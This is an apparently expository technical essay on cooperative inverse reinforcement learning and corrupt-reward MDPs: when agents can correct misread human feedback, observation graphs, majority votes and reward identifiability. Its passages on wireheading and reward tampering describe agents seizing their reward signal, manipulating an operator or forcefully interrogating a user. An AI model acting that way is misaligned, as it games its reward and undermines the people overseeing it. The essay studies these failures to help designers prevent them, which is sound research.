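A step earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the state the human prefers and 0 otherwise. The agent has nothing more to learn, so it can average the two reward functions. A step that ends in s₂ is worth 0.9 on average, and one that ends in s₁ is worth 0.1. The optimal policy is to always choose a₂, which has an expected return of 9 when γ = 0.9, compared with 1 for always choosing a₁.

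If the agent chooses w once in s₂ and then goes back to a₂, the first step is equally likely to end in either state, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. Each wait therefore lowers the expected return by 0.4 without giving the agent any information.

If the agent learned for certain which state she prefers, its expected return would rise from 9 to 10, so it would give up as much as 1 unit of return to find out. With γ = 0.999, it would give up as much as 100. But none of its actions reveals which state she prefers, so the agent is wrong one time in ten whatever the value of γ, unlike in the wait-or-commit example, where patience makes a difference.

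If H1 is true, the agent earns 0 at every step while the optimal policy for H1 would earn 1, so no policy could have higher regret. The agent's belief of 0.9 is correct if s₂ is corrupt one time in ten, so it isn't overconfident. Averaged over both hypotheses, it loses 0.1 per step, and only the human who wanted s₁ bears that loss.

Once the agent has settled on a₂, the human's actions can't help her, because a₂ takes them to s₂ whatever she does. Neither of her actions is better than the other, so under the usual human models she is equally likely to choose either. An agent that kept choosing a₂ would so learn nothing from watching her, even if someone repaired the camera in s₂.

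### What the match depends on

The two hypotheses fit the same data only under further conditions. Everitt and colleagues specify what the agent sees in s₂ after choosing w, but not what it sees after forcing a state. If the glare made both of the human's actions look like h₂, the agent could test for corruption by choosing a₂ and watching her. Under H2, it would see h₁ about half of the time, because she would have no reason to prefer either action when hers has no effect, whereas under H1 it would see only h₂. For the hypotheses to predict the same observations, the glare has to swap the two actions, so that the agent sees an even mixture in both cases.

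The human must also never make a mistake in s₂. Under H1, a mistake would be h₂, which the agent would see as h₁, and the players would certainly stay. Under H2, a mistake would be h₁, which the agent would see correctly, and the players would certainly move. The agent would therefore know which hypothesis was true after seeing a single h₁.

Suppose she makes a mistake one time in twenty under either hypothesis. Waiting in s₂ then lowers the immediate expected reward by 0.425, from 0.9 to 0.475, and has a 5 per cent chance of revealing which hypothesis is true. With γ = 0.99, this chance is worth 0.05 × 0.1 × 99 = 0.495, so the agent should wait in s₂ until she makes a mistake. With γ = 0.9, it is worth only 0.045, so the agent should choose a₂ from the start. Chan and colleagues' finding that an agent can learn more from an imperfect human holds here in an extreme form, if the agent is patient.

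A human who teaches could also reveal her preference in s₁. Her actions have no effect there, so she can use them as signals without losing any reward, and the agent sees them correctly. Suppose the players have agreed that in s₁ she takes h₁ if she prefers s₁ and h₂ if she prefers s₂. The agent can force a₁, then force a₂ while she signals, and know her preference from the third step on. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9 + 98.01 = 99.0, compared with 90 for always choosing a₂. The policy that gets stuck is therefore a best response to a human who doesn't signal this way, but for a patient agent it is not part of the optimal policy pair.

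### Giving both players the same actions

A reader of Everitt's post noticed that the agent can move from s₁ to s₂ at any time, but the human can't. This means that she can't show which state she prefers while they are in s₁. The reader asked what would happen if the agent could take only the actions available to the human.

Everitt replied that the agent doesn't need to be able to move to s₂. The players could drift there at random, as long as the agent can force them to stay once they arrive. If they had a one-in-ten chance of drifting from s₁ to s₂ at each step, they would reach s₂ after ten steps on average, and the agent would then keep them there. Everitt thinks what matters is that the human's action in s₁ carries no information about s₂.

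The numbers support this reply, but restricting the agent can also greatly reduce the expected return. Suppose that γ = 0.9, they start in s₂, and the agent loses a₁ and a₂, so it can only choose w. If H1 is true, she gets them out of s₂ after two steps on average and they stay in s₁, as she wants. This earns 9.1 instead of 0. If H2 is true, they also end up in s₁ for good, because nobody can take them back to s₂, and they earn 0.9 instead of 10. Since the agent assigns probability 0.9 to H2, the restriction reduces the expected return from 9 to 1.7.

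Giving the human more power works better. If she can move from s₁ to s₂ whenever the agent chooses w there, the agent can force a₁ once and then wait. She will stay in s₁ or move to s₂ depending on which she prefers, and the agent will see which she does. With γ = 0.9 this is worth 0.1 + 9 = 9.1, slightly more than the 9 from staying in s₂. With γ = 0.99 it is worth 99.1, compared with 90. An agent with γ below 8/9 would still stay in s₂, because the reward it expects to lose during the one step in s₁ would outweigh the later gain. Its mistake would then last for a different reason, since the agent could collect the evidence but would choose not to.

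### Three causes of lasting error

The agent that never cooks the new dish and the firm that stops varying its advertising both make that kind of mistake. Either could collect the evidence, but the expected gain is too small to justify doing so.

In Everitt and colleagues' example, the agent stops learning because no action available to it would produce different observations under the two remaining hypotheses, H1 and H2. Its prior therefore permanently determines which state it prefers.

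*Human Control* (2023) gives another example. An operator wants one of three options, each equally likely, and the agent can manipulate the operator before hearing a request. In one model, manipulation shifts the request one place around the cycle of options, and in the other it shifts the request two places. The three requests are therefore equally likely under both models, so the agent can't learn from the request which model is right. An agent that manipulates the operator and then undoes the shift has an expected utility above 2/3 if it assumes the right model. If it assumes the wrong one, it turns every shifted request into an option the operator didn't want. The CIRL agent manipulates the operator in either case, and its prior determines which correction it applies. An agent that doesn't manipulate the operator and follows the request has an expected utility of 2/3 under both models.

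The third cause is a prior that assigns the truth zero probability. Suppose the agent in the two-state example had never considered that s₂ might be corrupt. Once it saw h₂ there, it would be certain that the human preferred s₂, and it would expect to earn 1 per step rather than 0.9. It would also give up no reward to learn more, because it would believe there was nothing to learn.

Reliable outside evidence affects these agents differently. Suppose each receives a message stating what the human wants, from a source that is right 99 times in 100. The agent that gave the new dish a 10 per cent chance began with odds of 1:9. The message multiplies those odds by 99, to 11:1, so the agent cooks the dish. An agent with a belief of 0.1 in H1 makes the same update and moves to s₁. For the agent that gave corruption a probability of zero, the product in Bayes' rule is still zero, so it concludes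 that the message is wrong.

A designer can therefore reduce the first kind of error by making the agent more patient or making evidence easier to obtain. Reducing the second kind requires a new source of evidence, and reducing the third requires a larger set of hypotheses. Only an outside observer can tell which kind has occurred, because the agent follows its optimal policy in all three cases.

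### Does it help to treat observations only as evidence?

Everitt and colleagues built the example to address a dispute about *wireheading*, which is usually described as a reinforcement learning agent seizing control of its reward signal and giving itself the maximum. In a real reinforcement learning problem, the signal comes from the environment, so a capable agent may find that interfering with it is the easiest way to score well.

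Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who introduced CIRL, argued in conference slides that a reward signal is a human action that provides information about the true reward, and that it is a mistake to treat the signal as the reward itself (Russell, 2017). Hijacking the mechanism that produces the signal loses this information, so an agent trying to maximize the true reward gains nothing by faking the signal. In companion slides, Russell concluded that treating the signal as information avoids the wireheading problem.

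Others replied that the CIRL agent never observes the reward function itself. It observes only the human's choice of action, which depends on the reward function, and that observation can be wrong just as a reward signal can. According to Everitt and colleagues, AI safety researchers were making both arguments in informal discussions.

The disagreement depends partly on the definition of wireheading. Everitt's post counts an agent as wireheading whenever it is in a state where the observed reward differs from the true reward, and applies the same idea to misread human actions. The agent that stays in s₂ meets this definition, but it doesn't fit the usual picture because it isn't seeking false evidence. It stays because it thinks the human is happy there, and with γ = 0.9 it would give up as much as 1 unit of reward for an accurate view of her action. Russell argues that an agent won't corrupt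 evidence it knows to be useful, and the example is consistent with that. His argument doesn't cover cases where the evidence is already corrupt and the agent doesn't know it.

Everitt and colleagues also proved a general result about agents that treat an observed reward as evidence of the true one. Suppose there are ten states, with observed rewards ranging from 0.1 to 1. The agent can move between any two states in one step and knows that at most two are corrupt. After visiting every state, it settles on the one with the highest expected true reward. In a second world with the same observed rewards, that state is corrupt and really worth 0.1, while the state that looks worst is also corrupt and really worth 1. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it makes the same choice and loses 0.9 per step. With n such states, the loss approaches 1 − 1/n per step.

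The proof concerns the worst case, and it rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is. But an agent that thinks the second world very unlikely may still be doing as well as possible on average. Earlier, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an agent that learns a utility function from its rewards, and constrained its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead.

Everitt and colleagues concede that a CIRL agent may be less vulnerable than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, because the example of failure they construct for it is "substantially more involved". A single faulty state can mislead a reinforcement learning agent. For example, a shower might short-circuit a house robot's reward sensor and make the sensor report the maximum reward. The two-state CIRL example needs a misreading that favours the corrupt state, a value of p that fits the misreading, a human who can't reveal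 her preference elsewhere and an agent that can hold both players in place. The example shows that a lasting mistake is possible, but not how often one would occur.

Misreadings are plausible. Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment that the error should lie in the human's behaviour instead, and Everitt replied by pointing to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a neural network to misclassify them. Either player's sensors can also miss things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines games in which an assistant must decide whether to take actions that interfere with observations.

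A later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), supports part of Russell's case with diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to the reward. If every path from the human's data to the reward goes through the agent's later choices, the data affect the reward only through what the agent learns from them. The agent's only reason to influence the data is then to make them more informative about the true reward function.

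A grid example illustrates this. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, and standing on certain other squares lets the agent change it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets the reward for both objects to 1 and collects everything. An agent that tries to learn the intended reward function goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy, and it ignores a source it knows is unreliable. The agent in the two-state example doesn't know which sources are reliable.

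Even an agent that only wants better information could behave badly, for example by forcefully interrogating the user, as Everitt and colleagues mention in the 2019 paper. Their result also assumes that the data don't change the world directly, which is false in a CIRL game whenever the human's action helps determine the next state. The agent may then override her action because of the state it would lead to, as the agent in s₂ does each time it chooses a₂.

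A further assumption is that the reward doesn't depend on the data. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, question whether an agent could ever learn this. Suppose people send an agent a large reward when something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. As in the two-state example, the data fit both hypotheses, but the consequence here is worse because an agent that acts on the wrong one has a reason to take control of the signal. Cohen and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning as a possible way to avoid the problem, but also raise concerns about it.

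## Checking whether the evidence can correct the mistake

Whether an agent can correct a mistake like the one in the two-state example depends on where it can find evidence about each state's reward. A designer can check this before building the agent by using Everitt and colleagues' model of false rewards.

### A model of corrupt rewards

A *corrupt reward MDP* is an ordinary MDP with a true reward function Ṙ and an added corruption function C. In state s, the agent observes

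R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In most states C_s changes nothing, but in the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, it makes the observed reward 1, whatever the true reward is. In another example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. C raises the observed reward on that loop.

An agent can correct for noise by averaging repeated measurements, because a noisy sensor is right on average, but in a corrupt state every repetition gives the same wrong number. The error can also be large, since a state with an observed reward of 1 may have a true reward of 0.

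The agent doesn't know Ṙ or C, only a class of worlds it might be in. Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its *worst-case regret*, its highest regret in any world in the class. They sum rewards over t steps without discounting.

### Why the designer has to limit corruption

If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy (Theorem 11 in the long version of the paper).

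Suppose a robot can stay in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or in the kitchen, where it observes 0. These observations may be correct, or both may be false, with the shower worth 0 and the kitchen worth 1. If the robot spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − f per step in the first case and f per step in the second. One of these is at least 1/2, so no policy has a lower worst-case loss than choosing a room by coin toss.

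The general proof pairs every world with a mirrored world that has true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) and corruption function C_s(1 − x). The agent observes the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way. Let M and m be the highest and lowest total reward that any policy can earn over t steps in the first world, and let G be what the agent's policy earns there. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, so the agent's policy earns t − G in the mirrored world, where the best policy earns t − m. Its regret is therefore M − G in the first world and G − m in the mirrored one. These add up to M − m, the regret of the worst policy, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2.

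Similar arguments appear in later work. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) compares two worlds in which an adversary replaces only a fraction of the rewards. The adversary can make the observed rewards follow the same distribution in both worlds although the true averages differ, so more data doesn't help tell the worlds apart. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) extends the model to other kinds of feedback, such as a user's approval of individual actions. Learning is still impossible there under arbitrary corruption.

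### Why a limit alone is not enough

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that the designer has made some states *safe*, meaning free of corruption, and that at most q of the other states, called *risky*, are corrupt. The safe states might be those in which the agent is back in the laboratory.

They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach every state and stay there, and for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so high rewards are common. Even so, if q is at least 2 and there are n risky states, an agent that seeks the true reward can lose 1 − 1/n per step, as in the last section's ten-state example (Theorem 16). An agent that maximises the observed reward can lose just as much.

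The example needs two corrupt states. If the agent's favourite state were the only corrupt one and were really worth 0.1, two of the ten states would be worth 0.1, which is more than the assumption allows. The state that looks worst must therefore be corrupt too. The safe states don't help correct the mistake, because in each one the agent learns only that state's reward.

Each state is the only source of evidence about itself, so if a corrupt state looks better than it is, the agent cannot discover this from anything it observes in other states.

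### Learning about one state from another

With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can learn about states other than the one it is in. In state s, it receives a randomly chosen state s′ and an observed reward R̂_s(s′), which is blank if s provides no evidence about s′. If s is corrupt, the observed reward may be false, whichever state it concerns; otherwise, it is always true.

An *observation graph* has an arrow from s to s′ if the agent can learn the reward of s′ while it is in s. The states with arrows to s′ are the observers of s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only observer is itself.

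Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that can travel between all the states can learn the true reward function if every state s′ meets at least one of two conditions (Theorem 19):

- at least one observer of s′ is safe
- s′ has more than 2q observers

Under the first condition, the agent can trust the safe observer. Under the second, at most q observers report a false reward and at least q + 1 report the true one, so the agent can take a majority vote.

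In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every report. The expected time is at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where D is the average travel time between the two states furthest apart. For 25 states, four actions and D = 5, this is about 330 billion steps. The bound shows that the time is finite, but it does not indicate how long a sensible agent would take.

Under the same conditions, the average regret per step of a Bayesian agent that maximises true reward falls to zero as the time horizon grows (Theorem 20). A different agent could explore until it knew the rewards and then use a standard learning algorithm, and its average regret would fall to zero in every world in the class. The Bayesian agent has the lowest expected regret under its prior, so it can't keep losing a fixed amount of reward per step in any world that it gives positive probability.

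This second result assumes an agent that doesn't discount. An agent that discounts may decide that visiting the observers isn't worth the lost reward, as the agent with γ below 8/9 did in the last section. The graph therefore shows whether the evidence exists, but not whether an agent following the optimal policy will collect it.

### Three small cases

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two states, s₁ and s₂, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. In each state, the agent receives a report of both states' rewards, and both reports are (0, 1). If the true rewards were anything else, both states would be corrupt, so the true rewards must be (0, 1).

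If each state reported only on itself, the agent would see 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. It could rule out (1, 0), which would make both reports false, but (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) would remain possible.

With q = 1, the theorem requires three observers. Two are enough in this example only because they agree. If the agent had seen (0, 1) from s₁ and (1, 0) from s₂, it couldn't have known which was true. A report is certainly true once more than q states give it, and 2q + 1 observers guarantee in advance that some report will meet this condition.

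Now suppose there are three rooms, each with reports on all three, and at most one is corrupt.

| Where the agent is | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 2 (glare) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The majority in each column gives the true rewards, 1, 0 and 0. The agent also learns that room 2 is corrupt. Since no other room can be corrupt, it can trust every report from the other rooms, even about a fourth room that has only one observer. Everitt and colleagues mention that excluding corrupt states this way allows a slightly weaker condition than the one in their theorem.

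The two-state CIRL example fails the test. The human's actions in s₁ provide no evidence about the rewards, so all the arrows start from s₂, which may be corrupt. Each state therefore has only one risky observer, but it needs either three risky observers or one safe one. If the human could move from s₁ to s₂, or if she signalled her preference in s₁, as in the last section's variants, s₁ would become a safe observer of both states and the example would pass.

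### Why human actions often provide too few observers

In a CIRL game, the agent sees only what the human does in the current state. Her action mostly shows which of the nearby states she prefers, so most arrows lead to states a few steps away.

In a long corridor of rooms where her actions provide evidence about rooms up to k doors away, a room near the middle has 2k + 1 observers, including itself, so it passes if k is at least q. The room at the end has k + 1 observers and passes only if k is at least 2q. If five rooms may be corrupt, the end room passes only if her actions provide evidence about rooms ten doors away.

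A larger world makes this harder, because q counts the corrupt states everywhere, while the observers of any one state are usually nearby. With 1,000 states, of which up to 1 per cent are corrupt, each state needs 21 observers. A designer who knows more about where corruption can occur can count corrupt observers locally instead, since the majority vote on s′ works whenever fewer than half of the observers of s′ are corrupt.

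Everitt and colleagues compare four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Where the agent can learn the reward of s′ | Does it pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward signal | only in s′ | only if there is no corruption |
| Human actions in CIRL | in states a few steps from s′ | often not |
| Stories | wherever it can hear or read them | yes, if there are enough such places |
| Careful human evaluations | in a safe state, such as the laboratory | yes |

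Stories can describe any state, however distant, but they can be corrupt, for example if the agent finds a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. The agent needs just one safe place to receive human evaluations. The answers in the table are judgements about realistic settings, not theorems. Everitt and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning "a borderline case" and worked out the graph for the two-state example "only heuristically". They leave open whether a direct version of the condition exists for CIRL.

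### When corrupt states agree

A majority vote depends on the limit q being correct. Suppose the designer assumes that at most one of the three rooms is corrupt, but rooms 1 and 2 have the same glare. The agent then sees (0, 1, 0) in both and (1, 0, 0) in room 3. It concludes that room 2 is the best and room 3 is the corrupt one, so it ignores the only correct reports it has.

A majority of rooms is more likely to be wrong in the same way if the errors have a common cause. If each of three rooms is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others, at least two are corrupt 2.8 per cent of the time. With five rooms, a majority is corrupt only 0.9 per cent of the time. But if all the rooms depend on one camera that has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, the majority vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many rooms there are. If every state is corrupt in a consistent way,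 the agent can't distinguish that world from one with no corruption.

The designer should therefore count independent sources of error rather than states. Rooms that share a camera should get one vote in total, and q should be the number of cameras that may be faulty.

This doesn't help if the human herself makes the same mistake everywhere. Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing irrational humans under different assumptions.

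### Actions reveal only relative rewards

The theorem assumes that the agent receives reports of absolute rewards, such as "room 2 is worth 0.7". The human's actions provide only comparisons.

Economists have studied what this leaves undetermined, because they infer people's preferences from similar data. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, presents a result that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. It concerns a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational human, who allows for the randomness of her own later choices when she plans. Two reward functions lead her to behave in the same way exactly when they differ by

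Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

for some function Φ of the state. Along any path, the terms cancel except for Φ at the starting state, which none of her actions can change.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two rooms. A human can stay in the current room or go to the other one. The second column below describes a human who is indifferent to everything. The third column adds the term above, with Φ equal to 0 in room 1 and 10 in room 2.

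| Action | Indifferent human | After adding the term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from room 1 to room 2 | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Go from room 2 to room 1 | 0 | 10 |

With the rewards in the third column, every plan that starts in room 1 is worth 0 and every plan that starts in room 2 is worth 10. A human with these rewards has no reason to prefer either action in either room, so she acts just like the indifferent human. An agent that watched her forever still couldn't tell whether staying in room 2 was worth 0 or 1.

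This does no harm while the transition probabilities stay the same, since both reward functions have the same optimal policies. But suppose the door out of room 2 starts to jam half the time, and each attempt to leave still earns the reward in the table. Under the reward function in the third column, the best plan is now to go into room 2 and keep trying the door, which is worth about 41 from inside the room. An agent that had learned this reward function would lead an indifferent human there with no benefit to the human.

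### What narrows the possibilities

If the reward depends only on the state, the human's actions can reveal more about it. According to Kang, they determine such a reward up to a constant if only constant functions Φ make the added term the same for all her actions in each state. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return.

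In the two-state CIRL example, this condition holds if the agent chooses w in s₂. The human's action there changes the chance of leaving by 0.5, so it also changes the added term unless Φ is the same in both states. If the agent saw her correctly and knew p, her actions in s₂ would be enough to identify the state she prefers. The condition fails if the agent always chooses a₂, because the added term is then the same for both of her actions, whatever Φ is. So the designer has to check the policy the agent will follow as well as the game.

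Knowing the reward of one action in every state also removes the ambiguity. In a study of bus maintenance, for example, the cost of a new engine is part of the model, so the researcher doesn't have to infer it. In the two-room example, a designer who knows that staying is worth 0 in both rooms can rule out the third column. If the agent will later work under different transition probabilities, the known reward has to be true, not just assumed for convenience.

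Another way is to watch the human under different transition probabilities. In the house with the jammed door, a human with the rewards in the third column would behave differently from an indifferent one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another. It also describes two environments where what is learned in the first carries over to the second, but not the reverse. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that transfer works if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even if the reward isn't fully known.

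Transitions in a CIRL game depend on the actions of both the human and the agent, so by varying its own policy, the agent can give the human several environments to act in, all in the same house.

The human also has to visit the relevant states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that her behaviour does not constrain the rewards for states and actions it never reaches. The designer can only add assumptions where evidence is missing. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a formula for all the reward functions that fit a given policy, then narrows the set by assuming a simple structure, such as a reward that is zero almost everywhere.

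For the majority vote, these results suggest counting the states from which the human's action would show whether s′ is better than s″, instead of counting observers of each state. The comparisons also have to connect. If her actions compare room 1 with room 2 and room 3 with room 4, but never compare a room from one pair with a room from the other, the agent can't tell which of the four is best.

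The same problem arises when the evidence comes from several people. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert an unknown reliability, which is negative for an adversarial expert. As with β, the agent can learn only the product of reliability and reward differences from the data, so it can put the experts' answers on one scale only if they have judged some of the same comparisons. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability also leaves the data unchanged, so the designer has to know from another source that at least one expert is honest, much as the majority vote needs a limit on q.

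### The limit on corruption has to come from outside

A CIRL game doesn't specify q, and the agent can't always infer it from the human's behaviour. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows this with a single state. Suppose the agent sees a cook reach for bread 70 per cent of the time and for a tomato 30 per cent of the time. If the camera replaces 30 per cent of her actions with a tomato, she may always be choosing bread. If it replaces only 10 per cent, she must be choosing a tomato about 22 per cent of the time. Both cases produce the same observations, so the agent can't learn how often she chooses each ingredient without knowing how often the camera replaces her actions.

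In recent methods, the designer still supplies this limit. The learner in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) receives an upper bound on the number of labels an adversary has flipped. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies several imperfect demonstrators and assumes a known bound ε on how much return each one loses compared with the best policy. The agent keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within the bound.

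This method doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. It can recover the right set of reward functions if, for every seriously wrong one, some demonstrator's behavior would be further from optimal than their bound ε allows. A new demonstrator who repeats what the others did may add nothing, but Kim and colleagues show when one is sure to rule out more reward functions. Their result assumes that the rewards of all combinations of state and action add up to 1. If the earlier demonstrators have covered N combinations and the new one spends a fraction α of their discounted time on others, an ε below α/N for the new demonstrator is enough. With N = 20 and α = 0.4, that means an ε below 0.02.

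This method eliminates a reward function as soon as one demonstrator exceeds their bound under it, whereas a majority vote can still be correct despite q false reports. If a designer sets even one bound too low, the agent may permanently discard the true reward function. Setting q or ε too high is safer because it only leaves more reward functions under consideration.

### The check in steps

1. List the states and draw the observation graph for the policy that the agent is likely to follow. Include an arrow from s to s′ only if different rewards in s′ would lead to different human behaviour, or other evidence, in s.
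2. Mark the states in which the agent certainly sees correctly. Group the others by shared causes of error, such as a common camera, and set q as the largest number of groups that could be corrupt. Write down the reason for this number, because the agent can't check it.
3. For each comparison between states that affects the agent's choice, look for a safe observer or observers in more than 2q groups.
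4. Check that these comparisons connect all the states the agent has to choose between. If the agent will work under new transition probabilities, add observations under different ones or find an action in each state whose reward is known.
5. For each comparison that fails, write down two hypotheses that predict the same observations but have different best policies. If both are plausible, the agent may stay in the wrong state forever, and it needs another source of evidence or a more cautious policy.
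6. For each comparison that passes, calculate whether the agent's optimal policy visits the observers at its actual discount factor. If it doesn't, the evidence exists but the agent won't collect it.

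## When the agent's model of the human is wrong

An agent can pass every step of this check and still infer the wrong preferences if it is wrong about how the human chooses. This can happen even when it sees many of her actions correctly.

### A human who acts against her own preferences

Stuart Armstrong, in a comment on Everitt's forum post, called it "a bit annoying" that the two-state example needs a misread action, and suggested replacing the human in s₂ with a simple automated system that chooses the wrong action. A programmer could easily make this mistake, and the agent does not fundamentally understand the difference between a human and an imperfect automated system.

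To simplify the example, suppose the camera works and the agent knows that p = 0, so in s₂ the action h₁ always gets the players out and h₂ does so half the time. The agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the human acts against her own preferences in s₂.

| State she prefers | How she acts in s₂ | Probability before | Her action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ | for her preference | 0.45 | h₁ |
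| s₁ | against it | 0.05 | h₂ |
| s₂ | for her preference | 0.45 | h₂ |
| s₂ | against it | 0.05 | h₁ |

The agent sees h₂, so its belief that she prefers s₂ becomes 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, as it did with the glare. Further observations don't change this belief, because h₂ gets the players out half of the time whichever state she prefers. The optimal policy is again to choose a₂ forever. If an automated system chose h₂ regardless of what she wanted, the belief would be 0.50/0.55 ≈ 0.91, and the policy would be the same.

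Unlike the original example, this one doesn't need a value of p that fits the misreading, so knowing the transition probabilities no longer protects the agent. A better camera wouldn't help either, and a designer following the check in the last section would mark s₂ as safe because the agent sees correctly there.

Everitt agreed that a human who acts irrationally in one state, for example because of drugs or propaganda, could be modelled in much the same way. Everitt preferred the sensor error because it doesn't require an irrational human, and because the post was about an agent that wireheads itself rather than the human.

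### A means taken for an end

A perfectly rational human can also mislead the agent, because people often enter a state only to reach another one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

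The main example has three states, which we can picture as a trip to a concert. The human waits at home for a bus (reward 0), rides the crowded bus (−1), reaches the concert (M) and then returns home. A bus comes with probability ε at each step. The agent drives the bus and can either take her to the concert or keep driving around with her on board. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step.

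Let ε = 1/15 and M = 20. A full trip takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or 1.12 per step. Driving around forever earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible average.

Now suppose the agent confuses a state's reward with its value, which includes later rewards. The bus has a low reward for her but a high value, because it leads to the concert.

| What the agent maximises | Home | Bus | Concert | Average, full trips | Average, staying on the bus |
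| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 85% reward, 15% value | 0 | 1.66 | 19.8 | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| Value only (home = 0) | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 2.10 | 16.8 |

In this example, the agent keeps her on the bus once value makes up more than about 13 per cent of the mixture. If ε = 1/1000 and M = 1000, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

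They also show how a common method of reward learning produces this confusion. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they choose by adding up the rewards within each clip. But people also consider where a clip leads. If two clips start in the same state and last one step, the starting state's reward cancels, and the choice depends on the values of the two states they end in. The method treats those values as rewards, so even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, it learns the value function plus a constant, provided the comparisons connect all the states. With ε = 1/15, the agent then stays on the bus whenever M is above about 1.08. Comparisons of longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

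The human can't correct this by saying she prefers the concert. The agent already ranks the concert above the bus, but it keeps her on the bus because going to the concert means a long wait at home afterwards.

An agent that uses the Boltzmann model described earlier avoids this mistake because Q includes later rewards. It could still make a similar mistake by assuming that the human plans less far ahead than she does.

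Marklund and colleagues expect problems when the human can rarely revisit the states she values most but can easily revisit an unrewarding state on the way to them. They find this pattern in Atari experiments that another team published in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, which supports their explanation. However, their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version and a remedy to future work.

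### A goal missing from the list

Uncertainty about the goal makes an agent cautious only when the goals it considers require different actions. Suppose the agent in the kitchen considers two meals, a meat sandwich and tomato soup, but the human wants a tomato sandwich, made of two slices of bread and one tomato. Both meals the agent considers need one unit of meat, so it can add meat first without seeing any risk. Doing so spoils her sandwich before she has done anything.

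Watching first doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent lets her cook alone and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 5.

| She adds | Belief in soup afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| (nothing yet) | 0.50 |
| Bread | 0.42 |
| Tomato | 0.98 |
| Bread | 0.52 |

The tomato is a mistake if the human wants a meat sandwich, and the second slice of bread is a mistake if the human wants soup. After both, the agent is about as undecided as it was at the start, although neither meal is still possible. Bayes' rule rescales the beliefs to add up to 1, which hides how badly both goals fit. Before rescaling, this sequence has a probability of only 0.04 per cent under the model, whereas someone who wants a meat sandwich adds bread, bread and meat in that order 8.7 per cent of the time. An agent that kept track of these probabilities could notice that something was wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remark that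 a robot seeing actions that are very unlikely under every goal would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

The agent can also be wrong about which options the human had. If she buys peanuts because the shop has run out of cashews, an agent that thinks there were cashews on the shelf will conclude that she prefers peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies these errors. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward function, of the options the agent thinks she had, so the agent updates strongly towards the opposite reward function. Other cases do much less harm, which suggests that a designer who is unsure which options the human had could choose to err on the safer side.

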